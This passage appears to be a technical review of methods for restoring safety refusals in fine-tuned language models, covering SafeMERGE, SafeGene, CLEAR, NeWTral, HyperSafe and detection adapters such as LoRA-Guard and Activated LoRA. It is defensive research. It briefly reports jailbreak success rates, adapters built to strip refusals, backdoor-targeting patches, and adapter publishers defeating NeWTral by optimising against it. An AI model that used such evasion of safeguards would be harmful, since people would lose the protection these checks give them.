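Three of the four merged models gave fewer harmful answers than the original models did before fine-tuning. A safety adapter adds training of its own, so it can improve on a weak starting point, whereas projection can only remove parts of an update. The adapter helped the two Qwen models most. Safe LoRA, which uses projection, recovered little safety on them, perhaps because their original safety training was too weak for it to restore much.

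The method of choosing layers also mattered. When Djuhera and colleagues picked layers by distance instead of by angle, Llama-3.1's maths score dropped to 42.1%, far below the 73.8% it had scored before any fine-tuning. I wouldn't expect blending two mild adapters to do that much damage, so the distance version may have had some other fault.

At the chosen settings, SafeMERGE changed 28 of 64 layers on Llama-2 and 34 of 56 on the Qwen models. A fine-tuner has to pick both the threshold and w, but the best thresholds all lay between 0.65 and 0.75, so a default near 0.7 might work for most people. Like projection, SafeMERGE still produces a single adapter. Djuhera and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to trick a model into answering, so the results apply only to direct harmful requests.

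### Why a safety adapter might leave other skills alone

A shared safety adapter would be little use if it made every derivative model worse at its intended tasks. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* that LoRA largely avoids this problem. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by training models to refuse 4,000 jailbreak prompts, with no ordinary conversations in the training data.

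On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, full fine-tuning cut the success rate of a set of jailbreaks from 18.3% to almost zero, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 54.5% to 9.3%. The model had also learned to refuse harmless requests. LoRA cut the jailbreak success rate to 0.45% and left the knowledge score at 53.5%. The benefit was smaller on Mistral-7B, whose knowledge score fell by about 3.5 points with LoRA.

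Mou and colleagues explain the difference through the directions in which a weight matrix responds to its inputs. They split each original matrix W₀ and each update ΔW into such directions, ranked by strength, and take the eight strongest from each. With those directions as the columns of V₀ and V_Δ, they compute

similarity = largest entry of V_ΔᵀV₀

A similarity of 1 means that the update and the original matrix share a direction, and 0 means that all the directions compared are at right angles. In that second case, the update has no effect on an input lying along the original matrix's main directions. The similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

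LoRA's similarity of just under 0.1 is close to what an unrelated update would produce. Llama-3.1-8B's internal activations have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large have a typical similarity of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. The largest of the 64 comparisons between two sets of eight directions would be about 0.04 by chance, and the largest across all the model's matrices would be higher still. The measure also covers only eight of the original matrix's directions. A full-rank matrix responds to every direction to some degree, so no update can be orthogonal to all of it.

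Two other results support the argument. The safety adapter had lower similarity than LoRA adapters for finance and code, and it damaged general skills less. Mou and colleagues also found that LoRA moved the model's internal activations less than full fine-tuning did on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks, as a safeguard should.

They call the adapter a "plug-and-play" patch because a developer can train a new one whenever testers find new attacks, without collecting general data to preserve the model's other skills. To simulate this, they divided 15 kinds of jailbreak into three groups and introduced them one at a time. The attack success rate against Llama fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, then 5.8% and finally 1.5%, while the model's knowledge score dropped by less than a point.

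In these experiments, Mou and colleagues applied each safety patch to the model it was trained for. A derivative also contains a task update, and they didn't measure whether the patch interferes with it. The two updates add together within a single matrix, but later layers process the combined result, so their effects can still interact.

### How SafeGene makes a reusable module

*SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) makes one safety module for each base model and attaches it to models that others have fine-tuned from that base.

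They start with an instruction-tuned model and damage a copy of it by fine-tuning on 320 harmful examples. They then freeze the damaged copy and train a rank-64 LoRA adapter on top of it to bring back the original's behaviour. The training objective is

L = L_safe + L_match + 0.5 L_harmless

L_safe is low when the damaged model gives safe answers to harmful requests. L_match is low when the damaged model's next-word probabilities match the original model's, and L_harmless is low when the damaged model still answers ordinary requests properly. The adapter therefore learns to repair a model that has lost its refusals, as many derivatives have.

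The next step removes the adapter from layers where it seems to matter least. Wang and colleagues measure the average size of each layer's activations on harmful text and on harmless text:

score = max(0, harmful average − γ × harmless average)

The constant γ sets how much a layer's activity on harmless text lowers its score. The method keeps the 70% of layers with the highest scores, on the theory that a safeguard should be placed where the model reacts most to harmful text. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, choosing layers by score gave a lower attack success rate than choosing the same number at random, and keeping 70% of the layers worked better than keeping all of them.

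Finally, they fit the module to a particular derivative by adjusting its strength in each layer:

W′ = W_derivative + sBA

The matrices B and A stay frozen, and each layer has its own number s, which starts at 1. Wang and colleagues tune these numbers on 64 harmful requests and 64 examples from the derivative's task. A penalty limits how far s moves from 1, and a weaker one pushes it towards 0 in layers that don't help. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, adapting the module means learning about 20 numbers.

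### SafeGene on five models and four tasks

Wang and colleagues tested the method on five instruction-tuned models. They fine-tuned each one separately on four tasks: sorting news stories by topic, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions. They trained each derivative on 9,000 examples. They then measured the attack success rate on three sets of harmful requests, using the classifier Beaver-dam-7B to evaluate the responses.

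| Model | ASR before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | With SafeGene | Change in task accuracy from adding SafeGene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 42.9% | 32.5% | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% | 29.5% | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% | 32.6% | −0.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 23.7% | 11.9% | +1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 40.2% | 35.8% | −0.7 |
| Average | 32.2% | 39.9% | 28.4% | +0.1 |

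*Averages over four tasks and three sets of harmful requests. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.*

The attack success rate (ASR) fell for all 20 derivatives, by 2.8 to 26 points. On average it ended slightly below its level before fine-tuning, though for two of the Qwen models it stayed slightly above that level. Llama-3-8B improved least, with a drop of 4.4 points.

Average accuracy was 90.06% without the module and 90.12% with it. The average rose only because GLM-4-9B's score on news stories increased by 5.9 points. The other 19 derivatives lost about a quarter of a point on average, which is still a small drop.

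These tasks don't show whether the module makes a model refuse too much. A derivative that sorts news stories rarely has reason to refuse, so its accuracy could hold steady while a chat assistant with the same module refused reasonable questions. Wang and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, and they recommend checking for it before anyone relies on the module.

An ASR of 28.4% also means that the repaired models still answered more than a quarter of the harmful requests, at least according to Beaver-dam-7B. The rates were much lower when Wang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-Flash, a general chat model, grade 2,400 answers from the four Qwen2.5-7B derivatives. It classed 80 attacks as successful after fine-tuning (3.3%) and 11 with SafeGene (0.5%). Beaver-dam-7B's figures for the same derivatives were 42.9% and 32.5%.

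The chat model judged the answers without the requests, so it could easily have missed harmful replies that look innocent on their own. Chat models also missed many harmful replies in the comparison of judges described earlier. Both judges' scores show that SafeGene helps, but its true effect could be anywhere from a modest reduction in successful attacks to the removal of most of them.

### SafeGene against other methods

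SafeGene beat Safe LoRA, SafeMERGE and SaLoRA on the two smaller sets of results that allow a comparison. Wang and colleagues describe SaLoRA as building a fixed safety module and changing the fine-tuning procedure around it, so anyone with a finished derivative model would have to retrain it to use SaLoRA.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: ASR | Qwen2.5-7B: accuracy | Qwen2.5-1.5B: ASR | Qwen2.5-1.5B: accuracy |
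|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 47.5% | 90.8% | 54.8% | 87.4% |
| Safe LoRA | 40.6% | 90.6% | 52.2% | 87.9% |
| SafeMERGE | 37.8% | 90.8% | 42.0% | 87.2% |
| SaLoRA | 36.8% | 90.9% | 46.4% | 86.5% |
| SafeGene | 33.8% | 91.0% | 32.0% | 87.1% |

*Averages over four tasks and two sets of harmful requests. SaLoRA's ASR on the smaller model is the average of its four task results; the paper prints 41.2%, which doesn't match them.*

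SafeGene's lead is clear on the smaller model and modest on the larger one, where SaLoRA came within three points. The three methods that need safety data all used the same 3,000 examples. However, the competing methods ran with default settings, and SafeGene adjusted its strength to each derivative. Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE both depend on a threshold whose effect varies by model, so tuning might have narrowed the gap.

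### Using the file as downloaded

Wang and colleagues tested the module with every s left at 1, which is the same as loading the file and doing nothing else. This result is especially useful because most people who download a module won't collect 64 harmful requests and run a calibration program.

| Qwen2.5-7B derivative | ASR without repair | Module as downloaded | Recalibrated module |
|---|---|---|---|
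| News topics | 50.6% | 35.3% | 34.3% |
| Sentiment | 56.4% | 36.4% | 34.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 43.4% | 36.5% | 35.0% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 47.9% | 35.7% | 34.2% |

*Results on the BeaverTails set of harmful requests.*

Without recalibration, ASR was only 1.0 to 1.6 points higher and accuracy was less than a point lower. The adapter still delivered about nine-tenths of the average improvement. If this held elsewhere, people could install a safety module without any expertise, and it could spread like any other adapter.

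But the evidence covers only one base model and one set of requests, and EnchTable's unscaled vector had no effect. The choice of derivatives may explain part of the difference in results. Wang and colleagues trained theirs with LoRA on 9,000 examples each, so these models probably stayed close to the original. Two of the three Llama-3 derivatives that Wu and colleagues downloaded were trained on at least half a million examples. The modules also differ. SafeGene trains its adapter to work at full strength, whereas a safety vector is only the difference between two sets of weights. A fair test would load SafeGene's file, unadjusted, onto a range of popular derivatives made by other people.

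Reuse is also limited to a single model family. SafeGene requires models to share an architecture and the places where the adapter attaches, so Wang and colleagues had to make five modules for their five models. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) takes the opposite approach and corrects each finished adapter individually.

### An adapter that responds to each prompt

A safety adapter that is always on affects harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. *CLEAR* (2026) tries to avoid this by varying the adapter's strength with the apparent risk of the prompt. A small network called a gate gives each prompt a number g between 0 and 1, and every adapted matrix becomes

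W′ = W + gΔW

The model first processes the prompt with the adapter off, and the gate computes g from the activations in three of the model's layers. g stays fixed for the whole answer. When g is near 0, the model behaves almost as if it had no adapter, and when g is near 1, it behaves like a model with an ordinary safety LoRA.

The researchers trained the gate and the adapter together on about 262,000 prompts, roughly half of them harmful. The gate learned from all the prompts, with extra weight on disguised attacks and on harmless prompts that look suspicious. The adapter learned only from the harmful prompts and safe answers to them.

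| Model | Safeguard | ASR | Over-refusal | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | 32.3% | 2.8% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | LoRA, always on | 0.0% | 6.4% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | CLEAR | 0.5% | 4.8% | 73.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 9.5% | 4.8% | 46.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | LoRA, always on | 1.0% | 4.4% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | CLEAR | 0.0% | 9.6% | 41.6% |

*Medians of three runs. ASR is on HarmBench, and over-refusal is on the harmless half of XSTest.*

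The gate protected maths skills well on Llama, where scores fell by more than eight points with the always-on adapter and by less than two with CLEAR. It protected them less well on Gemma. The always-on adapter is an ordinary LoRA trained for refusals, so these losses fit poorly with the claim that safety adapters barely affect other skills. The training data was far larger than the 4,000 examples that Mou and colleagues used, which may explain some of the difference.

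CLEAR refused slightly fewer harmless prompts than the always-on adapter on Llama, but more on Gemma. The test was XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. On Llama, CLEAR refused 12 of them and the always-on adapter refused 16. On Gemma, CLEAR refused 24 and the always-on adapter refused 11. The gate's mistakes are a likely cause. The adapter's training included no harmless prompts, so it learned little besides refusing, and a harmless prompt that gets a high g receives nearly the adapter's full effect.

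The gate seems to separate harmful from harmless prompts better on larger models. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, it did so best on the 7-billion-weight version. Even there, over-refusal rose from 4.0% to 6.4%, while ASR fell from 29% to 2%.

CLEAR is harder to share than an ordinary adapter. Users can't merge it into a model's weights, because g changes with every prompt, and standard software for loading LoRA files has no step that computes g. The gate also depends on the internal activations of a particular model, and further fine-tuning would shift those activations. The researchers trained a new gate and adapter for each model they tested. They didn't test a gate from one model on that model's derivatives, although most people would use a shared file that way.

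## A separate correction for every adapter

A shared safety adapter works best if all the derivatives of a model have lost their refusals in much the same way. If fine-tuning damages each derivative differently, the same safety adapter will work on some and fail on others. Several research groups therefore want to share a tool instead, built once for each base model. Anyone with an adapter for that model can run the tool to get a correction made specifically for their adapter.

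### One refusal direction on many derivatives

Han and Takahashi tested the shared-file approach on published derivatives, using a refusal direction. This is the difference between a model's average internal activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. They take a direction v of length 1 from the instruction-tuned model and change each chosen weight matrix by

ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

The term vᵀW is the part of the matrix's output that lies along v. With λ = 0.2, the patch increases that part by 20% and leaves the rest of the output unchanged. The patch requires no training and loads like an ordinary rank-1 adapter.

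One such patch raised the average safety score of the eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 points they had lost. However, three of the eight lost one to two points on an overall average that also counts cyber misuse, over-refusal and general knowledge. Differences that small are uncertain, because all three judge models agreed on only 22% of the answers.

Han and Takahashi also compared each derivative's own refusal direction with that of its instruction-tuned base. The cosine between the two didn't predict which models the shared patch would help. It ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 within the Llama family, which seems to favour individual corrections, but one derivative with a low cosine gained 6.5 points overall, and a Qwen derivative with a cosine near 1 barely changed. One of the three Llama models that got worse lost 1.8 points, but it gained 0.5 when the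 researchers computed the shared direction from a different set of harmless prompts. The loss was therefore at least partly due to how they had first computed that direction.

*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison of refusal directions to build a separate patch for each third-party adapter in under 20 seconds, but it targets hidden backdoors.

### How NeWTral translates an adapter

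Neural Weight Translation, or NeWTral, is a 2026 method that takes the weights of a finished adapter and produces a corrected adapter of the same size. The person running it needs neither the adapter's original training data nor any safety data.

NeWTral's developers trained it on pairs of adapters. They chose eight professional domains, including medicine, law, finance and chemistry, and collected about ten datasets for each. For every dataset, they trained one adapter on the domain data alone and another on the same data mixed with examples of safe behaviour. In each domain, they used eight pairs for training and two for testing. They did this for seven pre-trained models with 7 to 72 billion weights.

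An adapter's A and B matrices come in several shapes, but a simple neural network needs an input of fixed length. NeWTral therefore has a separate translator for each shape. Each translator receives one matrix as a list of numbers and outputs a list of the same length, which is then reshaped into a matrix. All the training adapters had rank 32, so an adapter of any other rank needs converting first.

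Each shape actually has two translators. The aggressive one predicts the safe adapter's weights directly, and its training minimises the squared error of that prediction. The cautious one uses a technique called flow matching. During training, the program picks points on the straight line between the unsafe weights w_u and the safe weights w_s:

x(t) = (1 − t)w_u + t w_s

Here t runs from 0 to 1. At each point, the network learns to predict the direction of travel, w_s − w_u. To correct a new adapter, the program starts from the adapter's weights and takes many small steps in the predicted direction.

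A small network called a router then mixes the two results, choosing a number g between 0 and 1 for each matrix:

W_corrected = (1 − g)W_cautious + gW_aggressive

The router bases g on six features of the unsafe matrix, such as the average and spread of its weights and the depth of its layer. Its training minimises the squared distance from W_corrected to W_cautious plus the squared distance from W_corrected to the true safe matrix W_s. If D is the difference W_aggressive − W_cautious, the best value of g is

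g = ⟨W_s − W_cautious, D⟩ / (2‖D‖²)

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If the aggressive translator reproduced the safe matrix perfectly, W_s − W_cautious would equal D and g would be exactly 0.5, so even a perfect aggressive translation gets only half the weight. In practice, g averaged between about 0.18 and 0.30, depending on the type of matrix. But it tended to be higher when the unsafe matrix was further from its safe counterpart. Across 1,568 matrices from Qwen2.5-7B, g had a correlation of 0.85 with the relative distance between the two, which the router isn't given when it corrects an adapter.

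### Results on the developers' own adapters

| Adapter | ASR | Knowledge fidelity | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on domain data only | 69.8% | – | – |
| Trained with safety data as well | 1.4% | 88.9% | −2.8 |
| Cautious translator | 29.9% | 95.1% | −0.5 |
| Aggressive translator | 13.2% | 67.0% | −23.0 |
| NeWTral, both translators mixed | 13.3% | 88.1% | −3.7 |

*Averages over seven models. ASR is the mean from two classifiers and a keyword check, and the last column is in percentage points.*

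Mixing worked well, with NeWTral matching the aggressive translator's ASR while losing far fewer correct answers. Its knowledge fidelity of 88% measures how closely the corrected adapter's answers to harmless questions resemble the original adapter's, not the share of knowledge that survived. Adapters trained with safety data from the start scored only 89%. The change in correct answers is a more direct measure of retained knowledge, but the test had just 160 questions, so NeWTral's loss of 3.7 points is hard to distinguish from the 2.8 points lost with ordinary safety training.

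To ensure that any refusals came from the translation, the developers used pre-trained models for all seven, none of which had ever learned to refuse. NeWTral therefore added refusals, whereas most people who load a safety adapter want to restore refusals that an instruction-tuned model used to have. Using NeWTral on a chat model would require training a new set of paired adapters for that model.

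The remaining ASR ranged from about 7% on Llama-3.1-8B to 23% on Qwen2.5-72B. It was also above 20% on Llama-3.1-70B, the other very large model. The translators worked well on unfamiliar subjects. When the developers left academic, biomedical or chemistry adapters out of training and then tested on them, the ASR measured by Llama Guard, one of the two classifiers, rose by 0.7 to 6.7 points on the four models they tried.

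NeWTral was less effective against jailbreaks. An automated attack that keeps rewording a request succeeded 27.9% of the time against corrected adapters, compared with 71.8% against uncorrected ones. The developers also found that a publisher can defeat NeWTral by optimising an adapter against it. The tool is therefore suited to adapters whose publishers were careless or did not have it in mind.

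### Adapters downloaded from Hugging Face

The developers also ran NeWTral on 14 adapters that other people had published on Hugging Face. Some did unrelated jobs such as correcting scanned text, some covered the same professional domains, and others had makers who deliberately removed refusals or trained them to give harmful advice. Across 1,000 harmful prompts, the share of answers that were both harmful and coherent fell from 49.2% to 34.9%.

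Twelve of the 14 adapters improved, and the other two got worse by 4 and 6 percentage points. The best result was on an adapter that gave reckless financial advice, where harmful answers fell from 63% to 16%. On an adapter made to remove refusals, they fell from 80% to 42%. The effect also varied by prompt, with 207 answers changing from harmful to safe and 61 from safe to harmful. Empty or garbled answers stayed below 3% and the average answer was about as long as before, so the improvement didn't come from breaking the models.

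This effect is much smaller than the one on the developers' own adapters. With the guard classifier as the only judge, the share of harmful answers fell from 67% to 12% on those adapters and from 51% to 37% on the downloaded ones. Unfamiliar subjects probably explain little of the difference, since leaving a whole domain out of training had worsened results by only a few points. Unfamiliar training methods are a more likely cause, because the translators were trained on adapters that one team made with one recipe, and other people use different ranks, learning rates and amounts of data.

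Rank was a particular problem. NeWTral converts adapters of other ranks to their closest rank-32 equivalents. One rank-64 adapter passed through unchanged until this step was added, after which its harmful answers fell by 20 points. Two adapters got worse, and in both, a large share of the matrices still went through untranslated. Five of the 14 adapters were also made for instruction-tuned models, but the developers tested them on the pre-trained versions that NeWTral supports. These tests show that NeWTral can change such adapters, but not how the adapters would then behave on the instruction-tuned models people use them with.

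A tool for general use would probably need training pairs that cover the range of recipes on public hosts. Producing those pairs is a large job for each base model, although only the tool's maker has to do it. Correcting one adapter for Qwen2.5-7B took about nine and a half minutes, compared with 17 minutes to train one with a safety penalty.

### Comparison with projection and pruning

NeWTral's developers tested it against three of the repair methods that calculate a correction from a reference pair of models or adapters.

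| Method | Starting model | ASR before repair | ASR after repair | Share of ASR removed | Knowledge fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Pre-trained | 71.4% | 53.7% | 25% | 65.6% |
| SPLoRA | Instruction-tuned | 54.1% | 46.8% | 14% | 73.2% |
| CSULoRA | Instruction-tuned | 54.1% | 43.6% | 19% | 68.0% |
| NeWTral | Pre-trained | 71.4% | 10.5% | 85% | 87.4% |

*Repair methods in the test by NeWTral's developers. NeWTral's ASR differs slightly from the previous table because this comparison covers fewer models.*

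The starting models differ because SPLoRA and CSULoRA are designed for adapters on instruction-tuned models, which have original refusals to restore. Their final ASRs are therefore not directly comparable with NeWTral's. The share of the starting ASR that each method removes is a fairer measure, and NeWTral leads by a wide margin on that too. But NeWTral had already been trained on about 64 pairs of adapters from the same eight domains, while the other methods had no such training.

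The competing methods also did far worse here than in their own papers. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues found that CSULoRA lowered ASR substantially while keeping most of what the models had gained from fine-tuning. One possible reason is that NeWTral's developers trained each domain adapter for up to 500 passes over its data, while most studies of lost refusals use between one and five. An adapter trained for that long may have moved so far from the original model that shrinking or deleting parts of it no longer restores the refusals. The developers also ran Safe LoRA in an unusual form, using the safe adapter for each domain as its reference instead of the difference between the public pre-trained and instruction-tuned models, which the original method uses.

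### Whether corrections point the same way

The developers have a different explanation for these failures. Each competing method estimates one set of safe directions and applies it to every adapter, which makes sense only if different adapters need similar corrections. Their pairs allowed them to check this. For each domain, they subtracted the unsafe adapter's update from the safe adapter's update:

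Δ = ΔW_safe − ΔW_unsafe

The developers then measured the cosine between the corrections for different domains. Comparing all 28 pairs of the eight domains across the 196 adapted matrices in Qwen2.5-7B gave 5,488 cosines. The average was 0.028, and none exceeded 0.30. For scale, the average cosine between an unsafe adapter's update and the update in its safe version was 0.207. They conclude that no fixed direction can make an arbitrary adapter safe.

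The two figures aren't quite comparable, because 0.028 is the cosine between two corrections and 0.207 is the cosine between two complete updates. A better baseline would be the cosine between two corrections trained separately for the same domain. LoRA can reach different weights from the same data when the random starting values change, so that cosine might also be low. If it were, we could infer little about the domains from 0.028.

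### HyperSafe and a safety network for each checkpoint

*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) also makes a different safeguard for every fine-tuned model, but without changing the model's weights. It generates a small side network that reads the model's activations while the model processes a prompt and gives the prompt a risk score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.5, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the fine-tuned model answers as usual.

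To set this up, the user runs 50 ordinary prompts from the model's own task through the model. For each layer l, the tool averages the activations after the last piece of text:

a_l = (1/50) × [h_l(x₁) + … + h_l(x₅₀)]

Here h_l(x) is the layer's activation for prompt x. Together these averages form a fingerprint of the fine-tuned model. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights, turns the fingerprint into a side network in less than a minute on one graphics processor. The side network has 12 layers and adds 3% to 4% to the model's size.

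Aliev and colleagues fine-tuned a model on each of 22 datasets and trained a side network for each fine-tuned model. The training used about 7,000 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails collection and harmless prompts from the model's own task. They then trained the hypernetwork to produce similar side networks from the fingerprints of 18 of these models and tested it on the other four. Repeating this with different groups of four gave 12 test models for each base model.

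| Base model | Test | Harmful answers: original model | After fine-tuning | With HyperSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | BeaverTails | 4.0% | 22.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AdvBench | 0.2% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | HEx-PHI | 4.0% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | BeaverTails | 3.6% | 19.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | AdvBench | 0.6% | 18.6% | 0.0% |
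| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | HEx-PHI | 4.7% | 30.8% | 0.1% |

*Averages over 12 test models for each base.*

Average task accuracy fell by 0.8 points on Llama and 0.2 on Qwen, although two of the Llama models lost about 3.5 points. The method produced the lowest rates of harmful answers of any so far, and two of the three test sets were not used in training. It can also reduce harm below the original model's level, because the side network blocks prompts that the original model would have answered.

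The experiments barely test for over-refusal. The harmless prompts used in training and testing came from the fine-tuned model's own task, such as quiz questions or news stories to classify. A side network could do very well by allowing anything that resembles the task and blocking anything that resembles BeaverTails. Aliev and colleagues' results don't show how it would treat a harmless question that sounds dangerous. Over-refusal is a real risk, because removing the part of the training that penalised wrongly blocked prompts reduced average accuracy on four tasks from 61.6% to 48.9%.

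Aliev and colleagues argue that a tailored network beats a general filter, and they compare HyperSafe with Llama Guard 4, a separate safety classifier with 12 billion weights. They list harmful rates on BeaverTails of 53.6% for Llama Guard and 0.1% for HyperSafe. But without any safeguard, the fine-tuned models gave harmful answers to only 22.4% of those prompts, and adding a filter can't raise that figure. The 53.6% must be the share of prompts that Llama Guard let through, many of which the model would have refused or answered harmlessly, so the comparison exaggerates HyperSafe's advantage.

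Two other results suggest that precise tailoring matters less than the design implies. Aliev and colleagues generated side networks for four Llama models fine-tuned with LoRA, then attached them unchanged to models that had learned the same tasks through full fine-tuning. The rate of harmful answers fell from 14.6% to 0.1%. In a separate test, they made the fingerprints without prompts from the model's own task. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points, and the rate of harmful answers rose only from 0.1% to 0.3%. They didn't test a single side network shared by every model. That test would show how much the individual versions add.

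### Whether a reusable adapter can still work

NeWTral's average cosine of 0.028 seems to contradict the result for SafeGene, a reusable adapter from Wang and colleagues that delivered about nine-tenths of its benefit on four derivatives without adjustment. Both results come from versions of Qwen2.5-7B, so model family can't explain the difference.

The base model's stage of training could explain part of it. SafeGene's derivatives came from the instruction-tuned model, which could already refuse. Fine-tuning had weakened that behaviour, and a general correction may have been enough to restore it. NeWTral's adapters ran on the pre-trained model, so the safe version of each adapter had to supply the refusals itself, and training could produce them differently each time.

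The tasks also differ. SafeGene's derivatives gave short answers, such as the topic of a news story or a yes or no. NeWTral's gave expert answers, and many of the harmful requests came from the same field as the training data. In chemistry, for example, the knowledge that makes an adapter useful can also make its answers dangerous. Safeguarding such a model with a fixed safety adapter would be harder than safeguarding one that classifies news stories.

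The most important difference is what each team measured. NeWTral's developers compared the weights of corrections that training had produced. Wang and colleagues added one correction to several models and counted the harmful answers. Many different changes to a model's weights can produce the same behaviour, so one correction could still work on every model even if the trained corrections look unrelated. Mou and colleagues found that safety updates are nearly orthogonal to a model's main directions, but this doesn't show whether one correction could work on every model either, because they compared safety updates with the original weights and not with each other.

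A cosine of 0.028 also leaves room for a shared component. Two random matrices of the sizes in Qwen2.5-7B would typically have a cosine below 0.001, so the overlap is small but probably not an accident. Suppose every domain's correction has the same length and consists of one shared part plus a part of its own, with all these parts at right angles to each other. The cosine between two corrections is then the squared length of the shared part divided by the squared length of the whole:

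0.028 = (shared length / total length)²

The shared part would be √0.028, or about 17%, of the length of each correction, so a fixed adapter pointing along it would have a cosine of 0.17 with every domain's correction. The changes made by NeWTral's cautious translator had a lower average cosine with the true corrections, 0.10, and covered less than a quarter of the distance, yet they cut the ASR from 70% to 30%. The developers may not have calculated the two cosines in exactly the same way, and finding the shared part accurately would take many more than eight domains. Even so, a correction can evidently work well while pointing in a very different direction from the one that training would have produced.

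The aggressive translator provides more direct evidence. Its corrected adapters for different domains were nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.909, compared with 0.085 for properly trained safe adapters. They still reduced the ASR to 13% across all eight domains. They also lost much of the domain expertise, as expected when a generic adapter replaces a domain adapter. A reusable safety adapter is added to the domain adapter instead of replacing it.

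The NeWTral paper also found that refusal looks much more uniform in a model's activations than in its weights. It fixed one refusal direction before loading any adapter, then measured how far the correction moved the model along that direction. The shift was 36.7 on harmful prompts and 6.1 on harmless questions from the adapter's field. Different weight changes thus produced much the same internal response, and a shared safety adapter would have to produce that response too.

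The 0.028 result is therefore a good reason to doubt projection methods' assumption that one set of directions in the weights can describe every adapter's safety. It is weaker evidence against adding one fixed safety adapter to many derivatives, because the four existing methods in the developers' comparison, including SaLoRA, all restrict or cut back the domain adapter, and none adds a separate safety adapter to it. A direct test would build a SafeGene module and a NeWTral translator for the same instruction-tuned model, then run them on the same downloaded adapters.

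## Detection adapters that do a job for the installer

The main reason to expect detection adapters to spread is that they are useful to whoever installs them. They give a verdict on a message, which a company's software can use to block the message, log it or send it to staff. Someone who loads a refusal module, by contrast, may never notice that it works.

Companies that put a chatbot in front of customers are the obvious installers. Etikala (2026), in *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI*, argues that an agent that can answer questions and use tools still isn't ready for users, and gives a bank's customer service agent as the example. The tutorial puts safety checks in a proxy, a program that inspects requests on their way to the agent, so the developer doesn't have to change the agent's code. Its publisher, Red Hat, sells OpenShift AI, so the tutorial is better evidence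 of what vendors think companies want than of what companies install.

### How one model does both jobs

The usual way to screen messages is to run a second model. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard Integration* explains how to run Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for harmful text, alongside a chat model. NVIDIA found that this worked significantly better than its "self-check" method, in which a model judges messages by following written instructions. But the original Llama Guard has 7 billion weights, so it needs about 14 gigabytes of memory on top of the chat model's. Such hardware demands can limit how often a company runs a guard like this. IBM's main Granite Guardian models do the same job as Llama Guard, and IBM recommends them for monitoring and spot checks. It suggests much smaller models where cost or speed matters more.

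With a detection adapter, the chat model does the screening itself. It answers the user with the adapter off. The software then adds a short marker to the conversation, switches the adapter on and has the model write a verdict. An early experiment, the "intrinsics" adapter for IBM's *Granite 3.0 8B Instruct*, labels a user's prompt Y for unsafe or N for safe.

The adapter takes up little space. It has rank 32 and adapts three 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in each of 40 layers, which gives 3 × 40 × 32 × (4,096 + 4,096) weights, or about 31 million. At 16 bits each, they occupy 63 megabytes, less than half a percent of the space Llama Guard needs.

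Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Guard*, designed a guard of this kind for phones, which may not have room for a second model. Their system uses one model for both tasks, writing answers with the original weights and classifying text with the adapted weights. They report that LoRA-Guard adds 100 to 1,000 times fewer weights than existing guards while maintaining accuracy. Compared with a guard of 7 billion weights, that would be 7 to 70 million.

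The two paths also protect the model's other skills. A detection adapter is off while the model writes its answer, so it can't lower maths scores the way the always-on refusal adapter in *CLEAR* did.

### Activated LoRA

Switching on an ordinary LoRA adapter in the middle of a conversation is slow. As a model processes text, it computes a key and a value for each token (a word or part of a word) and stores them in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the same text again. In each layer, the key for a token with input x is xW, where W is a weight matrix. The adapter changes this to x(W + ΔW), so the stored keys no longer apply, and the model must process the whole conversation again before evaluating it.

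Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, avoid the second reading by applying the adapter only from the marker onwards:

key before the marker = xW

key from the marker onwards = x(W + ΔW)

Values work the same way. Everything before the marker is identical to what the unadapted model would compute, so the detector can use the model's existing cache for that text. If the detector checks a prompt before the model answers, the model can reuse the detector's cache for that text. Several detectors can also share one cache.

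The memory savings grow with the length of the conversation. Suppose a model has 40 layers, and each layer stores a key and a value for every token, each made up of 1,024 numbers. At 16 bits per number, a 10,000-token conversation takes up about 1.6 gigabytes. Five ordinary LoRA detectors running at once would each need their own copy, or 8.2 gigabytes in total. Five activated LoRA detectors that each process ten new tokens would together add about 8 megabytes.

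Greenewald and colleagues timed both kinds of adapter on seven models with up to 14 billion weights. Each adapter wrote a 16-token assessment of an answer from the base model. Activated LoRA was 2 to 7 times as fast as the other kind on prompts of 250 tokens, and more than 20 times as fast for most models on the longest prompts.

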